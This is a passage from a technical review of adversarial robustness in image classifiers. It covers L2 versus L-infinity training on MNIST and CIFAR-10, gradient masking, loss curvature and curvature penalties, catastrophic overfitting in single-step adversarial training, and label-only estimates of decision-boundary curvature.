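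It is unclear whether the spheres explain the L2 result, because nobody has shown that MNIST digits are arranged like concentric spheres or that the network's boundary is near an L-infinity axis. A simpler explanation is that the L-infinity-trained network may have learned something like rounding each pixel at 0.5. Almost all MNIST pixels are fully black or fully white, so a filter that does this cancels any L-infinity perturbation of 0.3. In Schott and colleagues' tests, an ordinary network trained and tested with such a filter resisted 64% of the L-infinity attacks without adversarial training. An L2 attacker with a budget of 1.5 can push nine pixels across the threshold, since $9\times 0.5^2=1.5^2$. A network that learned something similar would therefore be weak against large changes to a few pixels, and changing four pixels or fewer was enough to make the L-infinity-trained network misclassify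 half the test digits.

### Did weak attacks distort the L2 figures?

Weak attacks made the L-infinity-trained network look too robust in the early L2 figures. Mądry and colleagues tested it with projected gradient descent and reported "quite good accuracy" even at an L2 budget of 4.5, three times the one in the table. In Schott and colleagues' tests at a budget of 1.5, a similar iterative gradient attack left 88% of the digits correctly classified. The Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's predicted labels and moves step by step from a misclassified image towards the original, left 37%. All the attacks together left 35%.

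Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, confirmed that the cause is gradient masking. When MNIST networks trained against L-infinity attacks are attacked in other norms, the gradient near a picture gives little useful guidance even if a successful perturbation is close by. More generally, Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, found that the attacks then in use sometimes drastically overestimated the distance to the boundary, and designed an attack whose result does not change when the class scores are rescaled.

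The 35% is an upper bound on the L-infinity-trained network's accuracy, and an unusually uncertain one because it depends heavily on the Boundary Attack. The best of the other L2 attacks left 71% of the digits correct. Several attacks brought the ordinary network below 20%, so the 8% measured for it is probably closer to its true accuracy. Better attacks could therefore narrow or remove the L-infinity-trained network's apparent L2 advantage.

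### Room to improve in both norms

The conflict between the best L2 and L-infinity boundaries limits a trained network only once its boundary is close to one of them. If a network separates the two spheres with a spherical boundary of radius 1.2, its reach is 0.2 in L2 and 0.0036 in L-infinity. Expanding the boundary to radius 2 multiplies both by five, with no trade-off at any point in the expansion.

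The MNIST figures are at least compatible with this kind of joint improvement. The median boundary distance in L-infinity was 0.08 for the ordinary network and 0.34 for the L-infinity-trained one, about a fourfold increase. If the L2 measurement is accurate, the median L2 distance also rose, from 1.1 to 1.4, an increase of at most about a quarter.

Tramèr and Boneh proved a trade-off between L1 and L-infinity robustness for a simple artificial problem. They also measured how well single networks resist several kinds of attack, training them on whichever attack was strongest for each picture. These networks, including ones trained against L1 and L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10, usually made 5 to 10% more errors against each kind of attack than networks trained against that kind alone. The exception was MNIST, where a network trained against L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks together classified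 only about half the pictures correctly under attack, partly because it had learned to mask its gradients from the L1 and L2 attacks used in training.

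## Loss curvature before and after adversarial training

The best L2 boundary for the concentric spheres has a known formula, but a trained network's boundary does not, and much of the early work on the geometry of adversarial training measured the loss around each image instead. This work reversed an influential explanation of adversarial examples, that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

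### The view that networks are too linear

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that linear behavior can explain adversarial examples, which earlier accounts had blamed on extreme nonlinearity and overfitting. An L-infinity attacker can change a linear score by ε times the L1 norm of the weights. If the average size of the weights stays the same, this change grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. They suspected that deep networks fail in the same way, because many use components such as the ReLU, which are easy to train because they behave almost linearly.

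Goodfellow and colleagues' main evidence was an attack that treats the loss as linear. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel value by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits. The researchers saw a tension between linear models, which are easy to train, and nonlinear models, which might resist attack.

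The success of FGSM shows that the gradient at an image still indicates how to increase the loss some distance away, but it does not show that linearity causes the vulnerability. By the distance formula for a flat boundary, an image is vulnerable when the weights have a large L1 norm compared with the score. Linearity only lets an attacker exploit this in one step.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested a literal version of the hypothesis, in which an image and its FGSM counterpart lie in the same linear region of the network. They lay in different regions, and the network was more nonlinear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. The paper treats this as a refutation. But the loss can be close to linear across many regions if the gradient barely changes between them, so measuring how much the gradient changes is more useful.

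### The fine-tuning study

In 2018, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured loss curvature before and after adversarial training. They took ResNet-18 networks already trained on CIFAR-10 or SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, and fine-tuned them on adversarial examples for 20 passes through the data on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN. Starting with trained networks let them separate the effect of the adversarial examples from the other effects of training from scratch.

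They generated the examples with DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation. It treats the class scores as linear, steps to the resulting flat boundary, and repeats until the predicted class changes. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, whose review shares two authors with the 2018 study, identify these as L2 examples.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used finite differences to estimate the eigenvalues of the loss Hessian at 100 random test images, then averaged the sorted eigenvalues across images. In the original networks, most of the 3,072 eigenvalues were close to zero and a few were large. Adversarial fine-tuning greatly reduced the large ones. The decision boundary also looked flatter and lay farther from the image in cross-sections containing the boundary's normal and one random direction. These cross-sections are only illustrations, and direct measurements of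 boundary curvature came later.

The CIFAR-10 network became much more robust, even though the test attacks were in L-infinity, with a budget of 4/255, and the fine-tuning examples were in L2:

| Attack | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| L-infinity DeepFool | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| Projected gradient descent, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| Projected gradient descent, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

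Training on L2 perturbations can therefore improve robustness to L-infinity perturbations, at least at half the usual L-infinity budget. The study did not include a network fine-tuned on L-infinity examples, so it cannot show whether the choice of norm affects how much the curvature falls.

In the fine-tuned network, a single attack step did nearly as well as twenty. The difference was 4.1 percentage points, compared with 37.8 before fine-tuning. If the loss is linear across the L-infinity cube, its gradient is the same everywhere, so one FGSM step reaches the corner with the highest loss and later steps can't increase the loss further. In the original network, the gradient soon changed direction, so an attack that recomputed it found many perturbations that FGSM missed.

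The fall in the largest eigenvalue is weak evidence of how the decision boundary's own curvature changed. The average cosine between the gradient and the direction of greatest loss curvature rose from 0.43 before fine-tuning to 0.90 afterwards. Two random directions in this space would have a cosine of about 0.02. Most of the largest eigenvalue in the fine-tuned network therefore appears to come from curvature along the gradient, as all of it does in a linear classifier, and the formula for boundary curvature projects this component out.

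### Flatness can help an attacker

A flatter boundary may also make a network easier to attack for someone who cannot compute its gradients. Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai (2021), in *Adversarial Training May Be a Double-Edged Sword*, studied attackers who see only the label a network returns. Such attacks generally estimate the boundary normal near an image from repeated queries, and the estimate is more accurate where the normal changes little along the boundary.

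Rahmati and colleagues compared an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet. DeepFool, with full access to the networks, needed perturbations of L2 length 0.209 for the ordinary network and 3.618 for the adversarially trained one, about 17 times as long. Attacks that used only predicted labels gave a smaller ratio, particularly with few queries. Boundary flatness may not fully explain this, because an attack with too few queries does not find the nearest part of either boundary, and this error matters more when the true distance is very small, as it is for the ordinary network.

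The comparison between attacks is better evidence of a flatter boundary. An attack that assumes a flat boundary matched a leading rival on the ordinary network and did much better on the adversarially trained one. DeepFool also needed a median of two iterations on the adversarially trained network, compared with four on the ordinary one. Although flatness made the boundary easier to find, the adversarially trained network still required a larger perturbation at any given number of queries because training had moved the boundary farther away.

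### A bound on the L2 distance

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues derived a relation between loss curvature and boundary distance for two classes. Let $g$ and $H$ be the gradient and Hessian of the loss at an image, and let $c=\log 2-\ell(x)$ be the amount by which the loss must rise to reach the boundary. If the loss is roughly quadratic near the image, a perturbation $r$ crosses the boundary when

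$$g\cdot r+\tfrac12\, r^{\top}Hr\ge c .$$

For a perturbation of L2 length $\alpha$, the first term is at most $\alpha\|g\|_2$. The second is at most $\tfrac12\nu\alpha^2$, where $\nu$ is the largest eigenvalue of $H$, which the derivation assumes to be positive. The smallest successful perturbation must therefore satisfy $\alpha\|g\|_2+\tfrac12\nu\alpha^2\ge c$, and solving for $\alpha$ gives

$$\alpha\ge\frac{\|g\|_2}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|_2^2}}-1\right).$$

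For an upper bound, one can step along the eigenvector $u$ that belongs to $\nu$, in whichever direction the gradient favours. The result is the same expression with $|g\cdot u|$ in place of $\|g\|_2$, so the two bounds meet when the gradient points along $u$. With a gradient of length 1, a loss gap of 1 and $|g\cdot u|=0.5$, the bounds are:

| Largest eigenvalue $\nu$ | Lower bound on L2 distance | Upper bound |
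|---|---|---|
| 0 (limit) | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

Higher curvature brings the boundary closer if the gradient and the loss gap stay fixed, but in real networks both can change. For a linear classifier with a weight vector of length 1 and an image with a score of 2, the true distance to the boundary is 2. The largest eigenvalue of the logistic loss at the image is 0.105, and the quadratic formula estimates the distance as 2.34. Doubling all the scores doesn't move the boundary, but the eigenvalue falls to 0.071 because the loss levels off when the classifier is confident, and the estimate rises to 3.89. The bound holds for the quadratic approximation, which can be poor at the boundary when the classifier is confident at the image.

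### The same bound in L-infinity

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues derived the bound in L2 and noted that standard inequalities between norms extend it to L-infinity. That amounts to dividing the lower bound by $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55. A direct derivation is more informative. For a perturbation of L-infinity size $\alpha$, the gradient term is at most $\alpha\|g\|_1$, and the curvature term is at most $\tfrac12\alpha^2M$, where

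$$M=\max_{\|s\|_\infty\le1}s^{\top}Hs .$$

The lower bound becomes

$$\alpha\ge\frac{\|g\|_1}{M}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2Mc}{\|g\|_1^2}}-1\right).$$

$M$ is the largest value of the quadratic form over the unit $L_\infty$ ball, and $\nu$ is its largest value over the unit $L_2$ ball. If the loss curves only along a unit vector $u$, then $H=\nu uu^{\top}$ and $M=\nu\|u\|_1^2$. $M$ equals $\nu$ when $u$ lies along a single pixel value and $3072\,\nu$ when $u$ has equal weight on all 3,072 pixel values. Rotating $u$ can therefore change $M$ by a factor of 3,072 without changing any eigenvalue of $H$.

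The effect on distance can be just as large. Suppose the gradient has length 1 and lies along one pixel value, and the loss gap is again 1. Without curvature, the distance is 1 in both norms. Now add a curvature of 2, either along the same pixel value or spread evenly over all of them:

| Direction of the curvature | L2 distance | L-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|
| Same pixel value as the gradient | 0.62 | 0.62 |
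| All 3,072 equally | 0.86 | 0.018 (4.6/255) |

The first kind of curvature does more harm under L2 perturbations, and the second does far more under L-infinity perturbations. The relevant curvature therefore depends on the norm, as the size of the gradient does, and the Hessian's eigenvalues alone can't distinguish the two cases.

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, defined a measure that takes account of the norm and does not assume a quadratic loss:

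$$\gamma(\epsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta\cdot\nabla\ell(x)\big| .$$

The quantity $\gamma$ is the linear approximation's largest error anywhere in the cube, so the loss there cannot exceed $\ell(x)+\epsilon\|g\|_1+\gamma$. With two classes, every point in the cube is classified correctly if that sum is below $\log 2$. Qin and colleagues estimated $\gamma$ with a 50-step search, which could miss the worst point, so their measured values do not guarantee robustness.

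### Penalising curvature directly

Adversarial training might lower curvature as a side effect of whatever makes networks robust. To test this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues devised CURE (curvature regularisation), which lowers curvature without training on adversarial examples.

Their starting point was the sum of the squared eigenvalues of $H$. This equals the average of $\|Hz\|_2^2$ over random directions $z$ drawn from a standard Gaussian, and a finite difference of two gradients approximates each $Hz$. Averaging over many directions would be slow and mostly wasted, since only a few eigenvalues are large. CURE instead uses one direction per image. The gradient tends to point towards high curvature, so they took the sign of each of its entries and scaled the result to length one, $z=\mathrm{sign}(g)/\|\mathrm{sign}(g)\|_2$. The penalty is

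$$L_r=\|\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)\|_2^2 ,$$

and training minimises $\ell(x)+\lambda L_r$, where λ sets the penalty's weight. Nothing in this objective asks the network to classify perturbed images correctly. It only asks the gradient to stay the same after a step of length $h$.

They fine-tuned ordinary networks with this penalty for 20 passes through the data, increasing $h$ from 0 to 1.5 over the first five. Each update needed two gradient computations with respect to the loss, compared with around ten for training against a strong attack. They took the figures for adversarial training from Mądry and colleagues, and tested CURE on CIFAR-10 with 20-step attacks at 8/255:

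| Network and test images | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, unaltered | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, unaltered | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

On SVHN, with a budget of 12/255, CURE raised robust accuracy from 0.9% to 28.4%, compared with a published 33% for adversarial training. Curvature fell steadily during fine-tuning as robust accuracy rose, and the final eigenvalues resembled those of the adversarially fine-tuned network.

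### Does low curvature cause robustness?

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that reduced curvature drives the increase in robustness and is "not a mere by-product" of adversarial training. They changed the curvature penalty directly and robustness changed with it, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. Gradient masking does not explain the result, because the WideResNet still classified 41.1% of images correctly after 100 attack steps, and a gradient-free attack was less successful.

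Robust accuracy was slightly lower under the stronger attacks of AutoAttack, the sequence of four that RobustBench uses. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) reports 33.7% and 38.5% for the two CURE networks and 44.0% for the adversarially trained WideResNet of Mądry and colleagues. The gap between the two WideResNets thus grew from 4.4 to 5.5 points. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had suggested that the remaining gap reflects either effects beyond second order or poorly chosen settings for $h$ and λ.

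Qin and colleagues narrowed the gap between CURE and adversarial training by using each to train a WideResNet with a smooth activation function instead of ReLU. Under their strongest attack, CURE reached 45.4% accuracy and adversarial training 48.8%. Their own method, LLR, reached 51.1%. It penalises both γ and the change in loss that the gradient predicts at the point where linearity fails most. A penalty on departures from linearity throughout the cube can therefore do at least as well as adversarial training, so CURE's lower accuracy is not a good argument against the importance of flatness.

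It is harder to separate flatness from the size of the gradient. Qin and colleagues showed that, for the usual classification loss and where a certain quadratic approximation is accurate, every perturbation δ in the cube satisfies

$$|\delta\cdot\nabla\ell(x)|\lesssim\sqrt{2\gamma/p}\,,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Choosing δ to follow the sign of the gradient makes the left side $\epsilon\|g\|_1$. A network that makes γ small must then have a gradient with a small L1 norm as well. The intuition is that this loss bends whenever the class scores change, so it can stay nearly linear across the cube only by changing little. The robustness bounds contain both the gradient and the curvature, and a penalty on loss curvature can improve both. Leaving out LLR's explicit gradient term does not isolate curvature for the same reason. (A version without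 it, which used only two steps to search for the worst point, still reached 44.5%.)

Some evidence also suggests that the flatter of two networks can be less robust. When Qin and colleagues switched from their weakest attack to their strongest, accuracy fell by 3.1 points for the retrained CURE network and by 8.0 points for the adversarially trained one. A small drop suggests that the loss surface is nearly linear, since weak attacks already work well on such a surface. Yet the adversarially trained network was still 3.4 points more accurate under the strongest attack. This evidence is indirect because the attacks differed in loss function as well as number of steps.

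The CURE results also do not show whether flattening the loss in this way would protect equally well in L2, because all the reported robust accuracies are for L-infinity attacks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose the sign of the gradient because they were going to test in L-infinity, but they report that the gradient itself gave almost identical results. The two directions are usually close. Their cosine similarity is $\|g\|_1/(\sqrt d\,\|g\|_2)$, which is about 0.80 for a random direction in 3,072 dimensions.

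### When single-step training collapses

Adversarial training can make the loss more curved rather than flatter when the attack used in training takes only one step. Researchers often train with FGSM, a one-step attack, because it takes little compute. This works at first, but the network may then lose all its robustness within a single pass through the data, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting.

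Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, describe one such collapse in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under projected gradient descent dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. They also measured gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the cube around it. This cosine is 1 if the loss is linear in the cube, and it fell sharply at the collapse. Training had made the gradient misleading, because one step along its sign led to a point where the loss was low, although it was high elsewhere in the cube.

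Qin and colleagues saw the same pattern at the end of training. Networks trained with one or two attack steps had 0% robust accuracy and a γ of around 10. Those trained with four or more steps had about 46% robust accuracy and a γ of around 0.1.

*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) reports that, just before the collapse, the decision boundary starts to wrap around the image and its FGSM counterpart, and a misclassified region then opens between them. In one collapsed network trained at 8/255, accuracy was low for FGSM steps of 2/255 but high for steps of 6/255. The network had adapted to particular step sizes instead of the whole cube of allowed perturbations.

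The same paper uses the cosine between the gradients at the start and end of the attack step as an early warning. For a short step of size $\alpha$ in direction $v$, one minus this cosine is approximately

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\left\|\frac{P\,Hv}{\|g\|_2}\right\|_2^2 ,$$

where $P$ removes the component along the gradient. Projecting the Hessian and dividing by the gradient's length are also the two adjustments in the formula for boundary curvature, so this quantity measures how fast the gradient turns and ignores changes in its length. Here, though, $v$ is the sign of the gradient, so the movement is partly across the boundary instead of along it. In one run the cosine began to fall about 50 updates before the accuracies under FGSM and projected gradient descent visibly separated. That order of events fits the view that the bending of the loss surface leads to the collapse.

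### Why L-infinity training is more prone to collapse

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trace the problem to the L2 length of L-infinity perturbations. The error of a linear approximation grows with the squared L2 length of the step. An FGSM step at 8/255 has an L2 length of about 1.74, compared with 0.5 for the usual L2 budget, so the same curvature can produce an error up to 12 times as large.

Two of their experiments support this explanation. A common remedy is to start FGSM from a random point in the cube, which shortens the average perturbation to about the length of an ordinary FGSM step at 7/255. Using that shorter step without the random start gave 45.4% robust accuracy, against 45.6% with the random start and 36.4% with the full step. They stopped all three runs early, before any collapse could affect the results. In the other experiment, they trained with ten attack steps but moved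 each final perturbation to a corner of the cube. Training stayed stable and reached 50.6%, so even long perturbations are safe if the attack recomputes the gradient between steps.

The collapse also occurs with attacks other than FGSM. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports it for training with single-step L-infinity DeepFool at 8/255, but not at 6/255.

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, compared the norms directly by training a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with single-step attacks. L-infinity training at 8/255 collapsed and L2 training did not. However, the L2 budget was only 32/255 (about 0.125), a quarter of the usual one. Measured in L2, the L-infinity steps were about 14 times as long, so the potential error from the linear approximation was nearly 200 times as large. The comparison therefore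 cannot separate the effect of the perturbation's shape from the effect of its length.

Their theory gives no reason to think L2 training is safe at every budget. They show that repeatedly recomputing the gradient at the end of an L2 step converges on the best perturbation if

$$\frac{2\epsilon\|H\|}{\|g\|_2}<1 .$$

A larger ε can violate this condition just as a larger curvature can.

Mehouachi and Jabari propose a different cause, the concentration of the gradient in a few pixel values. They measure it with the participation ratio $(\|g\|_1/\|g\|_2)^2$, the square of the factor that converts between L2 and L-infinity distance at a flat boundary. A lower ratio means a more concentrated gradient. FGSM moves every pixel value by the full ε, however small its gradient entry. When the gradient is concentrated, most of the step's length therefore lies in directions with small gradient entries,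 where curvature can raise or lower the loss unpredictably. The participation ratio dropped sharply as training collapsed.

They also trained with norms between L2 and L-infinity. In an $L_p$ norm, the size of a perturbation $\delta$ is $(\sum_i|\delta_i|^p)^{1/p}$, which approaches the L-infinity norm as $p$ grows. With the perturbation limit fixed at 8/255, CIFAR-10 training remained stable for low values of $p$ but eventually collapsed for values of 32 and above. An adaptive version, which lowers $p$ for images with concentrated gradients, avoided the collapse. The adaptive version reached 19.8% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 6/255, compared with 0.08% for FGSM.

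But lowering $p$ also shortens the perturbation. At this budget, the maximum L2 length on CIFAR-10 is 1.74 for L-infinity, 1.35 for $p=32$, 0.23 for $p=4$ and 0.03 for $p=2$. The experiments with different norms therefore fit Andriushchenko and Flammarion's account as well as they fit gradient concentration. Concentration alone cannot be sufficient, because Lunk and colleagues found that L-infinity training makes gradients sparser even in networks that remain robust.

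## Curvature estimated in models trained under each norm

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss and used only L2 examples for adversarial fine-tuning. Sun measured the curvature of the decision boundary in networks that other researchers had trained against L2 or L-infinity perturbations. Sun's method uses only the networks' predicted labels.

Sun posted the study in May 2025 and withdrew it that July with the comment "This article contains several flaws", without specifying them. A revised version appeared in 2026 in the proceedings of a workshop on symmetry and geometry in neural representations. In it, Sun still reports a statistical connection between boundary curvature and robustness.

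### Fitting a circle from labels

Sun starts with two pictures of different classes, a source and a target, and finds a point on the edge of the region that the network assigns to the target's class. An attack then moves this point towards the source in steps, keeping it on the edge, and each step gives one estimate of curvature.

The curvature estimate comes from a two-dimensional slice through the input space that contains the source, the boundary point A and an estimated boundary normal at A. The boundary appears in this slice as a curve. A search along a semicircle with diameter from the source to A finds a second boundary point, B. If the boundary in the slice were straight, B would be the point on it closest to the source.

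Many circles pass through both A and B, so Sun needs a third point to choose one. Each circle has a point closest to the source, and these closest points form a path from the source to B. The network's label switches to the target class somewhere along that path, and the point where it switches is a third boundary point. The estimated curvature is one divided by the radius of the circle whose closest point is there.

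Put the source at the origin and A at $(1,0)$. Let γ be the angle at the source between A and B, and θ the angle between A and the third point. The centre of the circle and its curvature are then

$$x_0=\frac{\tan\gamma}{2(\tan\gamma-\tan\theta)},\qquad y_0=x_0\tan\theta,\qquad \hat\kappa=\frac{1}{\sqrt{(x_0-1)^2+y_0^2}} .$$

With γ = 30° and θ = 20°, the centre is at about $(1.35,\,0.49)$, the radius is 0.61 and the curvature is 1.65. If the third point coincides with B, the circle becomes a straight line with zero curvature.

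Because the three points are some distance apart, the method can give a nonzero estimate even though a ReLU network's boundary has zero curvature almost everywhere, but the spacing of the points affects the result. The distance between A and B is $\sin\gamma$ in these units, and a circle through both must have a radius of at least half that distance, so the estimate cannot exceed $2/\sin\gamma$. This limit is low when the attack moves in long steps, but when the attack has almost stalled, A and B nearly coincide and the estimate can be very large. Sun discarded values above 1,000 as bad estimates made near points where the attack gets stuck.

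A single slice also shows how the boundary bends in only one of the 3,071 directions along it. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard used a stricter definition in *Robustness of classifiers* (2016). At each boundary point they took the largest ball that touches the boundary there and fits inside one class's region, and they defined the curvature by the smallest such ball anywhere on the boundary. A sharp bend in any direction makes that ball small, but it affects Sun's circle only if the slice cuts across it.

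The evidence that a circle fits well is mixed. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, following the path of closest points shortened the perturbation more in each of the first ten steps than following an exaggerated or flattened version of the path. On ImageNet, the attack that followed the path exactly reached an average L2 distance of 64.23 after 1,000 queries, slightly worse than the 63.91 of a similar attack that doesn't use curvature. A version with a flattened path reached 62.78. Sun acknowledges that the circular assumption "is not well justified" and that the estimates depend heavily on the course of the attack.

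### The measurements

All of Sun's adversarially trained networks came from RobustBench. The CIFAR-10 networks share one architecture, WideResNet-28-10, and include three trained under L2 and four under L-infinity. The ImageNet networks are ResNet-50s, three of them trained under L-infinity and none under L2. Sun tested each network on 100 random pairs of images. The attack ran for 20 steps on the standard CIFAR-10 network and 30 on the robust ones, where it converges more slowly, and for 40 and 60 steps, respectively, on ImageNet.

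Sun sorted the estimates by L2 distance from the source and averaged their logarithms within each range. The logarithms cannot be base ten, because no value was above 1,000 and yet some averages exceed 3, so they are presumably natural. A difference of 1 then means a ratio of about 2.7. These are the CIFAR-10 results, with lower numbers for flatter boundaries:

| Training norm | Robust accuracy | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 | 5–6 |
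|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard) | 0% | −0.63 | 0.18 | 1.17 | 1.58 | 1.43 |
| L2 | 66.44% | −1.75 | −1.64 | −0.93 | −0.97 | −1.41 |
| L2 | 78.80% | −3.32 | −3.41 | −3.18 | −2.78 | −2.39 |
| L2 | 83.68% | −3.12 | −3.33 | −2.65 | −2.34 | −1.37 |
| L-infinity | 54.92% | −1.90 | −1.82 | −1.10 | −1.01 | −0.74 |
| L-infinity | 57.14% | −1.64 | −1.48 | −1.59 | −1.46 | −1.34 |
| L-infinity | 59.64% | −1.70 | −1.55 | −1.64 | −1.37 | −1.20 |
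| L-infinity | 67.73% | −3.03 | −2.57 | −2.10 | −1.74 | −1.53 |

The distances on ImageNet are longer because the pictures have more pixels:

| Training norm | Robust accuracy | 30–40 | 40–50 | 50–60 | 60–70 | 70–80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard) | 0% | 3.24 | 3.34 | 3.39 | 3.42 | 3.44 |
| L-infinity | 26.24% | 0.59 | 1.24 | 1.93 | 1.93 | 2.14 |
| L-infinity | 29.22% | 0.80 | 1.60 | 1.79 | 2.36 | 2.36 |
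| L-infinity | 34.96% | 0.17 | 1.07 | 1.45 | 1.91 | 2.10 |

In the nearest CIFAR-10 range, the standard network's boundary is 3 to 15 times as curved as the L2 networks' boundaries and 3 to 11 times as curved as the L-infinity networks' boundaries. On ImageNet, the corresponding ratios are 11 to 22.

Sun concludes that adversarial training flattens the local boundary under either norm, and that among robust networks a flatter boundary goes with higher robust accuracy. The tables support the first conclusion much better than the second. All ten adversarially trained networks have lower estimates than the matching standard network at every distance, and even the smallest difference, 1.01, corresponds to a ratio of 2.7. The comparison between norms, however, includes only the seven CIFAR-10 networks.

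### Does a more robust network have a flatter boundary?

The L2 network with 78.80% robust accuracy has a flatter boundary than the 83.68% network at every distance. Beyond a distance of 5, even the 66.44% network has a marginally flatter boundary than the 83.68% network. Among the L-infinity networks, the least robust has a flatter boundary than the next two up to a distance of 3, and a more curved boundary than both after that. On ImageNet, the 29.22% network has a more curved boundary than the 26.24% network in four of the five ranges.

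Some of these reversals could be chance. Sun gives no margins of error for the main results, but in a smaller experiment the logarithms had a standard deviation of about 1.1. If each average in the tables comes from about a hundred independent estimates with that spread, a difference of less than about 0.3 could easily be chance. The two best L2 networks differ by 0.20 at the nearest distance and by 1.02 at the farthest.

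In the nearest range, the CIFAR-10 networks fall into two groups, four with average curvatures between −1.64 and −1.90 and three between −3.03 and −3.32. Both groups contain L2 and L-infinity networks. The flatter group includes the most robust networks of each norm, but within each group, ranking the networks by curvature hardly matches ranking them by robust accuracy. Sun's correlation therefore comes mostly from the gap between the groups.

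### What else differs between the networks

Training data could explain that gap. Sun attributes the 67.73% L-infinity network to a 2021 paper on "learnable boundary guided" training, but RobustBench lists the same robust accuracy, along with 92.16% accuracy on unaltered images, for a network from the 2024 paper *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*. The networks from the 2021 paper have a different architecture and reach only 52.86% and 53.57% robust accuracy. The mix-up probably arose because the model collection of Croce and colleagues lists both papers under the surname Cui.

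The correction matters because the 2024 network trained on 20 million synthetic images in addition to the original dataset. The two flattest L2 networks also come from papers that used synthetic images. RobustBench lists the L-infinity networks of the same size from those papers as trained on 1 million and 20 million synthetic images. The other three L-infinity networks in Sun's table have no synthetic images listed. One was pre-trained, another was compressed by removing connections, and the third was trained with a budget slightly below 8/255.

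More training images might flatten a boundary directly, by leaving fewer gaps in the data where it can bend freely, or indirectly, by making adversarial training work better. Sun's comparison cannot separate these explanations or isolate the effect of the training norm. Its most closely matched pair is the 83.68% L2 network and the 67.73% L-infinity network, which both come from recent work with synthetic data. Their averages are nearly equal at distances of 1 to 2 (−3.12 and −3.03). From 2 to 5 the L2 network is about twice as flat, and beyond 5 it is slightly more curved. A cleaner test would train one architecture twice on the same images with the same recipe, changing only the norm.

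Robust accuracies are not comparable across norms because they are measured against different attacks. The L2 network, at 66.44%, and the L-infinity network, at 67.73%, have similar scores, and the L-infinity network's boundary is more than three times as flat at the nearest distance. But this difference does not show which norm flattens the boundary more at a given level of robustness.

### Networks trained on noise

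Sun also measured networks designed for randomised smoothing. In this method the classifier labels many copies of a picture, each with different Gaussian noise added, and answers with the most common label. The vote makes it possible to certify an L2 distance within which the answer cannot change. The standard deviation of the noise, σ, sets how strongly the method blurs the classifier. Sun used 50 pairs of pictures and found the following averages at the nearest and farthest distances:

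| Network | Nearest range | Farthest range |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | −0.26 | 1.54 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.12 | −0.72 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | −0.65 | −0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.50 | −1.47 | −1.35 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1.00 | −2.32 | −0.59 |
| ImageNet, standard | 3.24 | 3.44 |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.25 | 0.91 | 1.70 |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.50 | 0.34 | 1.04 |
| ImageNet, σ = 1.00 | 0.20 | −0.07 |

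The boundary is generally flatter with more noise. On ImageNet, the σ = 1.00 network is as flat at the nearest distance as the most robust adversarially trained network, and about nine times as flat at the farthest. Averaging over noise removes detail finer than σ, so if Sun queried the voting classifier rather than the underlying network, the vote alone would smooth the boundary. Either way, a network can have a flat boundary, and so a low curvature estimate, without training on adversarial examples in any norm.

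Three ImageNet networks built to cope with corruptions such as blur and fog had only slightly flatter boundaries than the standard network. They averaged between 2.71 and 2.87 at the nearest distance, compared with 3.24 for the standard network. This makes their boundaries 1.4 to 1.7 times as flat, whereas the ratios for adversarial training were 11 to 22. Sun found no strong relation between these networks' curvature and how well they resist corruptions, and suggests that corruptions are usually larger than adversarial perturbations and so need not flatten the boundary close to an image. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because Gaussian noise is large too. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.12 typically has an L2 length of 6.7, longer than any distance in Sun's table.

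### Distance and units

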